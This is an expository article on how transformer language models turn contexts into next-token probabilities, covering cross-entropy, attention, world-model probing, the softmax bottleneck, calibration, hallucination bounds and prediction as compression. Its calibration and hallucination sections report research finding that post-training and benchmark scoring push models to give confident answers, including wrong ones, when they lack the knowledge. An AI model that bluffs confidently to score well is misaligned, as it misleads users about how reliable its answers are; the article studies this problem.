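# How transformers represent probability distributions over text, and why next-token prediction can support complex inference

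## Tokens, contexts and what the training objective asks

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the opening of a sentence, it gives each possible next piece of text a number between zero and one, and these numbers sum to one. The large language models behind today's chat assistants are neural networks, which are long sequences of simple arithmetic operations whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are set by training rather than by a programmer. Almost all of them use the transformer, a design introduced in 2017, and begin training on a single task, predicting the next piece of existing text.

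Models first trained to predict the next token can answer questions, translate and write programs. Some researchers explain this by arguing that predicting text well forces a network to work out what produced it, while others argue that the network only recombines patterns of words. Judging between these views requires knowing what the training task rewards and what arithmetic the network performs.

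### Tokens and the chain rule

A token is a unit of text, such as a word, a piece of a word or a comma. A model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The context is all the tokens before the one to predict. The model uses the context to assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities form the next-token distribution. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, puts the internet text available for training at about 10¹³ tokens.

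Predicting one token at a time sounds like a narrow task. A basic identity of probability theory, the chain rule, makes it a broad one:

$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T) = P(x_1)\,P(x_2 \mid x_1)\cdots P(x_T \mid x_1, \dots, x_{T-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and the bar means "given". Suppose a text begins with "the" with probability 0.05, "dog" follows "the" with probability 0.01, and "barked" follows "the dog" with probability 0.1. The three-word text then has probability 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 20,000. The rule is exact for any source of text. Properties of a whole document, such as a rhyme scheme, a consistent plot or the legality of a chess game, must therefore be reflected in the next-token probabilities. A model with perfect next-token distributions would also give the correct probability for every possible document. The same factorisation lets a program generate text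 by drawing a token from the model's distribution, appending it to the context and repeating.

### Measuring a prediction in bits

Training needs a score. If the model gave probability $q$ to the token that actually came next, the cost is $-\log_2 q$ bits: one bit for a probability of 1/2, three bits for 1/8, and a cost that grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero. The cross-entropy loss is the average cost over a text of $T$ tokens:

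$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log_2 q(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Most software uses natural logarithms, which only changes the unit. Training repeatedly computes this loss on a batch of text, works out how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

How low can the loss go? Let $p$ be the true next-token distribution of the source in some context and $q$ the model's. The expected cost splits into two parts:

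$$-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 q(x) = \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)}_{\text{entropy } H(p)} + \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\text{divergence } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

Entropy measures how unpredictable the source is. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ equals $p$.

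Suppose a source continues "She poured the" with "tea" half the time and with "coffee" or "wine" a quarter of the time each. The entropy of the next token is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. A model that gives "tea" ¼, "coffee" ¼ and "wine" ½ has an average loss of ½ × 2 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 1 = 1.75 bits. The divergence is the 0.25-bit difference, and training cannot remove the other 1.5 bits. An excess of 0.25 bits on every token of a 1,000-token document adds up to 250 bits, which means that the model typically gives the document a probability about 2²⁵⁰ times lower than its true probability.

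Nobody knows the true distribution $p$ for human writing, since each context in a corpus usually has only one continuation, so many experiments use artificial sources whose probabilities the experimenters can calculate. The loss depends only on the network's output probabilities, so two networks with identical outputs get the same loss, even if one has a compact description of the source and the other has an enormous table of remembered cases.

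### One pass through a transformer

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, set out the standard calculation. It starts with embedding: the model replaces each token in the context with a vector, a list of numbers that it learned for that token, and typically combines this with information about the token's position. From then on every position carries one running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds something to it, in two steps:

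$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

The first addition comes from attention, the only part of the calculation that moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several parallel heads. Each head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It compares the query $Q_t$ at position $t$ with the key $K_{t'}$ at every position $t'$ by computing $Q_t \cdot K_{t'}/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the dimension of these vectors, and converts the results into weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at position $t$. In a language model, later positions get a weight of zero so that no prediction can use the token it is meant to predict.

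The second addition comes from a feed-forward layer (the MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, in the formula), which processes each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h' + b_1) + b_2$. The matrix $W_1$ expands the vector, $\sigma$ applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and $W_2$ shrinks the result back to the original length.

In the context "Anna grew up in Paris. At home she speaks", an attention head at the last position might give most of its weight to "Paris" and copy information about the city to that position. A feed-forward layer might then use this information to raise the eventual score for "French". This example is schematic, but it matches Barez and colleagues' report that attention mainly routes and combines information, while feed-forward layers often transform it or retrieve facts. After the last layer, one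 more matrix turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

Layers only add to the stream, so the vector at any depth equals the original embedding plus all contributions so far. The equations above omit layer normalisation, a rescaling step that complicates the sum a little. The additive structure still makes the stream a convenient place to measure or change what a network has computed.

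### Pretraining and post-training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, and the result is called a base model. Developers then post-train the base model on chosen examples and rewards. In one common method, they use human feedback to train a reward function, which then scores text that the model itself produces. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, described this method to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023.

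Pretraining and post-training give the output different meanings. Downes (2026) describes a comparison with two chess programs from Garrin McGoldrick's article *"Next-token predictor" is the wrong mental model for LLMs*. One program predicts the move a grandmaster would most likely play. The other, trained partly on its own games, picks the move with the best chance of winning. Both produce a next move, but it would be odd to call the second a next-move predictor. A post-trained language model still turns a context into a next-token distribution, but that distribution no longer has to match the frequencies of existing text. Mathematical results about ideal prediction therefore apply most directly to base models.

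### Hidden variables and Bayes' rule

Much of what determines the next token never appears in the text. Whether a restaurant reviewer enjoyed the meal is a hidden variable: a fact about the source that affects the tokens without being one of them. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to infer such a fact $z$ from a context $x$:

$$P(z \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid z)\,P(z)}{P(x)}$$

The prior $P(z)$ is the probability of $z$ before any text, and the posterior $P(z \mid x)$ is its probability given the context $x$. Suppose half of all reviewers disliked their meal, and "bland" makes up four words per thousand in unfavourable reviews and one per thousand in favourable ones. If the first word is "bland", the posterior probability that the reviewer disliked the meal is 0.004 × 0.5 / (0.004 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 0.5), or 0.8. Each further word updates this probability. If the hidden variable changes as the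 text goes on, the posterior over its current value is called a belief state.

A program could predict reviews fairly well without calculating anything like this, by storing which words tend to follow which. Researchers have long disagreed about whether language models do more than that.

### Understanding or parroting

In his conversation with Patel, Sutskever responded to the suggestion that a system trained to imitate people could never surpass them. He said that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" behind that token. He granted that the process is statistics, but argued that compressing the statistics of human writing requires understanding what in the world produces them, including people's thoughts, feelings and ideas. In a talk at Stanford the same year (Stanford eCorner, 2023), he treated very accurate prediction as a way to make the vague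 word "understanding" measurable.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) take the opposing view in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They start from the linguists' idea that a language pairs forms with meanings, and argue that a model has no access to the meanings because its training data contain only the forms. They argue that a model, unlike a human writer, has nothing to communicate, no idea of its reader and no "model of the world". Its text looks coherent, in their view, because human readers supply the coherence. They call a language model a stochastic parrot, a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". They also point out that models had scored well on comprehension tests by exploiting accidental cues in the questions. Bender (2026) repeated the argument in the lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, along with a thought experiment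 about an intelligent octopus that has access only to the form of messages and so learns only patterns of form.

This disagreement is partly about words. A network could infer that a reviewer was unhappy, and predict the text better as a result, without having anything to communicate. But the claim that the network has no model of the world is about what it computes, and experiments can provide evidence about that.

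In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested a strong version of the parrot view, on which co-occurrence of tokens and similar surface patterns explain everything a model does. They described invented languages with unusual rules to several models, gave no example outputs, and collected 50 answers per model for each rule. Although ordinary text makes the correct answers unlikely, the models shifted towards them, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. Performance varied considerably, and Llama, included as a base model, shifted less. This evidence counts heavily against the strong version, but it doesn't show what the models represent, and Zimmerman and colleagues themselves say that plausible output does not reveal its mechanism. The philosophical paper *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) takes the middle position that models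 that reason in writing, unlike parrots, gain information from their own words but still lack a firm tie to the truth.

### What counts as a world model

The term "world model" has many meanings. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) traces its use in machine learning to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who meant an abstract representation that helps to predict future events. Dubois defines it so broadly that every language model is a world model, with the token sequence as the state of the world and the choice of the next token as the only action. That definition is consistent, but it means no experiment could show that a language model is not a world model.

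A more useful definition looks inside the network. A world model consists of internal variables that stand for states of the text's source, update as those states do, and contribute to the predictions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, make most of this precise. Their criteria cover the representation of states, and leave out any ability to simulate the effects of actions. Let $w$ be the state of the world, $\alpha(w)$ the text that it gives rise to, and $f_1$ the part of the network that turns text into activations, the numbers computed at some intermediate layer. The activations contain a world model if there is a simple function $g$ with

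$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

where $\varphi(w)$ is an understandable description of the world, such as "the reviewer is unhappy". Reading the activations then gives the same answer as looking at the world, at least approximately.

This criterion would be too easy to satisfy without further conditions. The same simple function must not work on the raw input, because then the network would have contributed nothing. Plain counts of which words occur together already contain rough information about geography, so this condition rules out more than one might expect. The description should not be readable directly from the output either, because then the task would have forced the network to produce it. It should also affect what the network does. Good performance is not enough to meet these conditions. A lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe perfectly, but Li and colleagues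 see no point in saying that the table has a model of the game. For general-purpose systems, they expect only local world models, which hold for some kinds of input and fail for others.

### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers usually look for $g$ with a linear probe. They run the model on many texts, record the activations $h$, label each text with the quantity of interest, and fit a linear map $Wh + b$ that predicts the label. If the map works on new texts, the activations contain the information in an accessible form. Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful one might compute the answer itself. As a check, they often fit a second probe to random labels. If the probes score 90% on the true labels and 85% on the random ones, the first score is weak evidence about what the network represents.

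Even a good probe shows only that information is there. As Barez and colleagues stress, later layers may never use it. To find out, researchers intervene: they change the activations deliberately and see whether the output changes as predicted. One method erases what the probe found, by removing the component of $h$ along the probe's direction $w$:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

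Activation patching instead copies that component from a run on one text into a run on another, and steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction. If erasure leaves the output unchanged, the network may still store the same information elsewhere. Steering can also change the output through pathways that the network does not normally use.

An early example shows both steps. Li and colleagues recount how Alec Radford and co-workers in 2017 trained an older type of network than the transformer to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. Although the network was given no sentiment labels, a single unit tracked whether a review was favourable well enough to rival the best sentiment classifiers of the time. The network wrote negative continuations when the researchers fixed that unit at zero, and positive ones when they fixed it at one. By the definition above, this is a very small world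 model, because the writer's mood affects the text without determining which character comes next.

### Three separate questions

Before training any network, we can derive mathematically what the best possible predictor of a source with known rules would compute. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) call Sutskever's intuition natural but not formal. They add that a predictor that knows all the rules of a source must still infer the source's current state from the tokens so far.

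A trained network has limited size and has seen limited data, and training may produce a shortcut that scores nearly as well as the ideal calculation. Theorems about the best predictor cannot rule this out, so evidence about what a given network computes has to come from probes and interventions on the network itself.

A network's representation of a variable may be accurate on familiar texts but wrong on unusual ones, or accurate on all texts but used only some of the time. Li and colleagues think many networks might combine a world model with assorted rules of thumb. In that case, a probe and an intervention could both succeed even though the world model explains only part of the network's behaviour.

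## How a transformer turns a context into probabilities

The simplest way to store next-token distributions, a table with a row for each context and a column for each token, would need far more text than is available. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible contexts of ten tokens. The roughly 10¹³ tokens of available internet text could fill in at most one row in 10³⁴, and real contexts often run to thousands of tokens. Most of the possible contexts are gibberish, but nearly all sensible long contexts are also missing from the available text. A table also keeps its rows separate, so an entry for "Anna grew up in Paris. At home she speaks" would not help predict the next token after "Otto grew up in Lyon. On the phone he speaks".

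A transformer instead computes a vector for each context, using the same weights for every context. Contexts that share relevant features can get similar vectors, and similar vectors lead to similar predictions. Training on the sentence about Paris can therefore improve the prediction for the sentence about Lyon, even if the Lyon sentence never appeared in the training text.

### From a vector to probabilities

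Let $h$ be the final vector for a context. The model also has a learned output vector $w_x$ of the same length for every token $x$ in the vocabulary. The logit of token $x$ is the dot product $z_x = h \cdot w_x$, and its probability under softmax is:

$$P(x \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{z_x/T}}{\sum_{x'} e^{z_{x'}/T}}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature, which equals 1 during ordinary training.

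Suppose vectors have only two entries and the vocabulary has three tokens. In the context vector, the first entry measures how strongly the context suggests that the next token is the name of a language. The second is positive if the context points to France and negative if it points to Germany. The sentence about Anna in Paris gets $h = (1.5, 0.5)$. The output vectors are (1, 1) for "French", (1, −1) for "German" and (0, 0) for "softly", so the logits are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If Anna grew up in Berlin, $h$ becomes (1.5, −0.5), and "French" and "German" swap probabilities. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, and a single entry rarely has such a clear meaning.

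Only differences between logits matter. Adding 5 to all three would leave the probabilities unchanged, and a difference of 1 always makes one token $e$, or about 2.7, times as likely as another at temperature 1. Changing the temperature stretches or shrinks these differences:

| Temperature | French | German | softly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

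Temperature does not affect how the tokens rank by probability. At a temperature near zero, a program generating text almost always picks the most probable token, while a high temperature gives more varied text with more unlikely words.

### The softmax bottleneck

If we add a fourth token, "Dutch", with the output vector (1, 0), its logit is always the average of the logits of "French" and "German". It can therefore never be the most likely of the three, even in a sentence about Amsterdam. Changing the vector to (1.5, 0) makes that possible, but the model still cannot produce some combinations of probabilities, because four logits have three independent differences and a context vector with two entries cannot set all three freely.

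*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) states the general limit in terms of the rank of the full table, with the logarithm of the true probability in every cell. The rank is the number of independent rows, from which weighted sums produce all the others. A model whose vectors have $d$ entries can only produce a table of logits with rank at most $d$. Softmax ignores a constant added to a whole row, and adding such constants can change the table's rank by at most one. So if $d$ is smaller than the true rank minus one, the model must give the wrong distribution in at least one context, however powerful its earlier layers are.

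Whether this matters depends on the rank of natural language, which nobody can measure without the true table. Yang and colleagues conjectured that the rank is high because small changes in context alter predictions in many ways. For example, "North" often precedes "Korea" in news about international politics, but rarely in a textbook on American domestic history. At the time, vectors typically had a few hundred entries and vocabularies had up to about 100,000 tokens. Averaging several softmax distributions, as they proposed, avoids the limit. Their method lowered the best perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between) on two standard benchmarks by up to 3.6 points.

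More recent papers disagree about how much the limit matters. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) cites several studies as evidence that it partly restricts what models can express in practice. But *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that vectors with two entries are enough to give the top token its correct probability, whatever the size of the vocabulary. This is possible because the output vectors can be placed around a circle. Pointing $h$ at a token's vector then gives that token the highest logit, and lengthening $h$ raises its probability towards one. The limit therefore mainly restricts the exact probabilities of the remaining tokens.

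Godey and Artzi argue that the narrow output layer does more harm during training. After each observed token, the ideal change to the logits is the observed outcome minus the predicted probabilities. In the example with three tokens, if "German" came next, training should raise its logit in proportion to 0.755 and lower those of "French" and "softly" in proportion to 0.665 and 0.090. With a real vocabulary, this change has tens of thousands of entries, and the training signal must pass back through a vector with far fewer. Godey and Artzi found that this step shrinks the signal by 95–99% in several families of trained models.

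That percentage alone doesn't show how much learning is lost, because the signal from single observed tokens is very noisy. So Godey and Artzi trained eight models of about two billion parameters with the same internal layers but different limits on the rank of the output layer, from 32 to 4,096. The highest-rank model reached the lowest-rank model's final loss with about one-sixteenth as much text. But a low rank also limits what a model can express, so they ran a second test where that limit didn't matter. They invented a language in which every text repeats a single symbol, so a model with suitable weights could predict everything after the first symbol almost perfectly. Learning became harder as the vocabulary grew, and with 131,072 symbols none of the training settings they tried worked properly.

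### How far do counting rules go?

A transformer's predictions might resemble counts of which words follow which, even though it does not store a table of contexts. Trigram models, which dominated in the 1980s and 1990s, use such counts to predict each word from the two before it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the openings "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". A trigram model uses only "out of" in both cases, so it cannot match "her mind" and "his mind" to the right openings. If the openings are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time.

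Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, compared transformers with a richer family of rules based on n-grams, or runs of $n$ tokens. Each rule takes up to seven recent tokens and keeps each one, drops it or replaces it with a wildcard. It then counts what followed the matching passages in the training text. For instance, after "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed "the", then any word, then "dog". For every prediction, Nguyen chose the rule whose distribution was closest to the transformer's. The rule and the transformer had the same most probable token in 79% of cases on unseen children's stories and in 68% on Wikipedia.

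These figures overstate how well the rules predict the transformer's output, because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the transformer's prediction. Chosen this way, a set of rules that each always predicted one fixed token would reach 100%. A single method fixed in advance, which uses the longest run of the most recent tokens, up to seven, that appears in the training text, reached only 57% and 44%. Even the best-fitting rules gave distributions considerably different from the transformer's. Making them match would require moving, on average, about 27% of the probability to different tokens on the stories and about 39% on Wikipedia.

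Nguyen calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations because they don't predict which rule will fit next. Even if they did, matching a model's outputs would not show how the model produces them. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters. Nguyen also notes that responding to a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics requires more than literal matches with the training text.

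*Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) tested the reverse case, in which an n-gram model generated the text. When that model's probabilities were arbitrary, transformers learned them less well than counting methods did. This is probably because transformers share features between contexts, which doesn't help when the probabilities for one context are unrelated to those for another.

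### Calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the tokens to which it gives a probability of 0.7 come next 70% of the time. A calibrated forecaster can still have little skill. For example, one who forecasts the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be rainy.

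The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort $N$ predictions into groups $B_m$ by confidence, then average the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

If a model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, and another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right, its calibration error is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0 = 0.1.

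Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration. If tokens with a predicted probability of 0.9 came next only 70% of the time, lowering those probabilities would reduce the cross-entropy loss. A network flexible enough to make that adjustment should have made it by the end of training.

Post-training often undoes this. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs of models on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They took the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D as the model's confidence in each option. They tested the post-trained models both with a plain prompt and in chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. Their results for expected calibration error were:

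| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

The average error rose from 0.06 to 0.22 between the base models and the post-trained models in chat format, while average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%. Most of the increase in error came from post-training rather than the format. Calibration can change while accuracy stays the same. In the temperature example, doubling every logit raises the probability of "French" from 0.665 to 0.867 without changing which answer comes first. *BaseCal* (2026) describes an earlier method that adjusts a post-trained model's temperature until its probabilities match those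 of its base model. A single temperature can undo this kind of uniform sharpening, but it cannot change how the model ranks the answers.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues explain the damage by citing research showing that the reward functions used in post-training often favour confident answers, whether or not they are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that developers rarely measure calibration, so nothing in the process protects it. The chat format also affects the models' probabilities. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked post-trained models whether a given answer was true, the models gave "true" a probability about 16 percentage points higher on average if the answer was in the assistant's turn instead of the user's.

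Base models are not calibrated in every sense. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked them to state their confidence as a percentage, the calibration error was between 0.17 and 0.52. Multiple-choice tests also cover only a few tokens. With artificial sources, researchers can instead compare a model's probabilities with exact posteriors, as a later section describes.

### Why good predictors make confident errors

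A calibrated predictor can still write falsehoods. Suppose a model has to complete a sentence about the birthday of someone whose birthday never appeared in its training text. A good next-token distribution would represent the uncertainty correctly by spreading the probability over all 365 dates. But generating text means drawing one of them, and the sentence "She was born on 7 March" doesn't show that its date had a probability of 1 in 365. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

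Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on how often they occur. Divide all plausible texts into a set $\mathcal{V}$ of valid ones and a set $\mathcal{E}$ of errors, and assume that the training text contains no errors. Now use the base model as a classifier. Half of the test texts come from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random, and the classifier labels a text valid if the model's probability for it is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of texts it labels wrongly (the subscript stands for "is it valid"), the rate at which the model generates errors satisfies

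$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\delta$, a simple measure of miscalibration, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives them.

Some of the classifier's mistakes are errors with a probability above the threshold of $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the model generates them at least as often as their share of $\mathcal{E}$. The other mistakes are valid texts below the threshold. If the training distribution puts a lot of probability below the threshold, a calibrated model must do so too. Valid texts can account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that probability, and errors make up the rest. Adding the probabilities of errors above and below the threshold gives the bound.

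Each birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is small. If the training text also contains no clue to the right date, the classifier cannot separate it from the wrong ones, and the model must often be wrong. Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such cases are with Alan Turing's method, which uses the share of items seen exactly once in a sample to estimate the probability that the next item is new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text occur exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals occur many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

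This result does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, though it matches the distribution of ordinary text poorly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the argument, expect a well-behaved post-trained model to be poorly calibrated, meaning that its output should depart from the frequencies of its training text. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, distinguish matching a given distribution from having confidence that reflects correctness. A model that declines to guess birthdays can have confidence that reflects correctness even if it fails to match the given distribution.

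So why does post-training leave so many confident errors? Kalai and colleagues blame the tests by which developers judge their models. Most award one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing always has the better expected score. Of ten popular benchmarks that they examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold $t$, and charging $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

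$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs three points.

The 2026 version includes measurements on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher ordinary accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost everything and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini abstains more and makes far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with an equivalent scoring rule stated in each question. The models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but when it was three or nine points, all four still scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

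The main objection is that incentives are not the root of the problem. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that hallucination follows from the nature of generative language models, and that better scoring helps only if a model can represent facts and detect when it lacks them. Some evidence counts against the strongest form of this view. Base models' probabilities on multiple-choice questions track how often they are right, and the four models on SimpleQA did respond to the stated penalties. But the negative scores fit either explanation. The models may be unable to tell which of their answers are wrong, or post-training may have taught them to answer anyway. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the 2025 analysis names both lack of ability and bad incentives as causes but does not separate them experimentally.

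## Why the best next-token predictor must infer hidden causes

In the birthday example, the training text contains no clue to the right date. More often, a context contains partial evidence about a fact it never states, such as whether a reviewer enjoyed the meal. A short proof shows that a predictor can reach the lowest possible cross-entropy loss only if its probabilities reflect that evidence exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes. The proof concerns only the probabilities a predictor gives. It is harder to explain what a network must store to produce them and why training would create it.

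### The lowest loss gives the posterior predictive

Recall that the expected cost in any one context is the entropy of the true distribution $p$ plus the divergence between $p$ and the model's distribution $q$. For every positive number $u$, $\ln u \le u - 1$, with equality only at $u = 1$. Setting $u = q(x)/p(x)$ gives

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \;\le\; \sum_x p(x)\left(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} - 1\right) = \sum_x q(x) - \sum_x p(x) \;\le\; 0$$

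where the sums run over the tokens that can actually come next. The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if $q$ equals $p$ for every token. The overall loss is an average over contexts, so a predictor minimises it by giving the true distribution in every context that can occur.

Now suppose the source has a hidden variable $z$. By the ordinary rules of probability, the true distribution after context $c$ is

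$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_z p(x \mid z, c)\,P(z \mid c)$$

This is the posterior predictive, the average of the predictions for each possible value of $z$, weighted by the posterior probability of that value. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) give essentially this proof in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* and describe the result as well known.

The variable $z$ does not appear in the loss, and the training text needs no labels for it. The posterior still affects the best prediction because the frequencies in the text already reflect it. For example, among reviews that begin with "bland", the share that later complain about the service depends on the fraction written by unhappy customers.

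### Two coins

Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly, writing down H for heads and T for tails. One coin lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. The person never writes down which coin they picked.

Before any toss, heads has probability 0.5. After one head, Bayes' rule gives the 80% coin a posterior probability of 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8. The probability of another head is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After two heads, the posterior rises to 16/17, and the probability of a third head is 13/17, or about 0.765. With more heads, the probability that the next toss is heads approaches 0.8 but never reaches it.

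Picking the likelier coin and treating that guess as certain gives worse predictions than the posterior predictive. After one head, this rule would predict another with probability 0.8, for an average log loss of 0.962 bits, compared with 0.904 bits for the posterior predictive.

Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% coin by four, and each tail divides them by four. If $d$ is the number of heads minus the number of tails, then

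$$P(\text{heads} \mid c) = \frac{0.8 \times 4^d + 0.2}{4^d + 1}$$

So the best predictor needs only one number from the context, however long the context is. The order of the tosses and their total number make no difference.

Inferring which coin is being tossed reduces the total log loss over a long text. The posterior predictive gives any sequence of tosses at least half the probability that the actual coin gives it, because half the prior was on that coin. Its total loss is therefore at most one bit higher than that of predictions made knowing the coin. Over 1,000 tosses, its expected loss is at most about 723 bits, compared with 1,000 bits for always predicting 0.5.

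### Prediction and compression

These totals in bits are also file sizes, because a method called arithmetic coding can turn any next-token predictor into a compressor that loses no information. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It keeps the part for the token that occurred, divides that part likewise for the next token, and so on. At the end it outputs a binary number that identifies the final interval. A decoder with the same predictor can repeat the divisions to recover the text.

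For three heads in a row, the two-coin predictor narrows the interval to 0–0.5, then 0–0.34, then 0–0.26. The binary code 00 stands for all numbers from 0 to 0.25, which lie inside the final interval, so two bits are enough for the three tosses. The sequence HTH has a probability of only 0.08 and takes five bits. In general, the code is less than two bits longer than $-\log_2$ of the probability that the predictor gave to the whole text. This overhead is negligible on a long text, and *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that compression then depends almost entirely on the quality of the predictions. Lowering the cross-entropy loss is therefore equivalent to shrinking the compressed file.

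Delétang and colleagues used trained language models in this way. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, a format designed for images, compressed the photographs to 58.5%, and FLAC, a format designed for audio, compressed the speech to 30.3%. Chinchilla's weights were fixed, so it must have inferred the regularities in each image or recording from the context alone.

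These figures don't count the model itself, which the decoder also needs. Llama 2, with seven billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, compared with 32.3% for the common program gzip. Adding Llama's weights makes the total about 14 times as large as the original text. A transformer with only 3.2 million parameters, trained on part of the same text, reached 17.7% even with its weights included. But it had learned little beyond text, and when used to compress photographs, it made them more than twice their original size.

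Compression is sometimes offered as evidence of understanding, as in Sutskever's argument about the statistics of human writing. Prediction and compression are exactly equivalent. Delétang and colleagues show that any compressor defines a predictor, which gives a text with a code of $\ell$ bits a probability proportional to $2^{-\ell}$. Gzip is therefore a predictor, although it works mainly by finding repeated strings. Some compression is possible without inferring anything about the source, but getting close to the limit of compression requires using nearly all the evidence about it, because any evidence a predictor fails to use makes the file longer.

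### Remembering more than the next token needs

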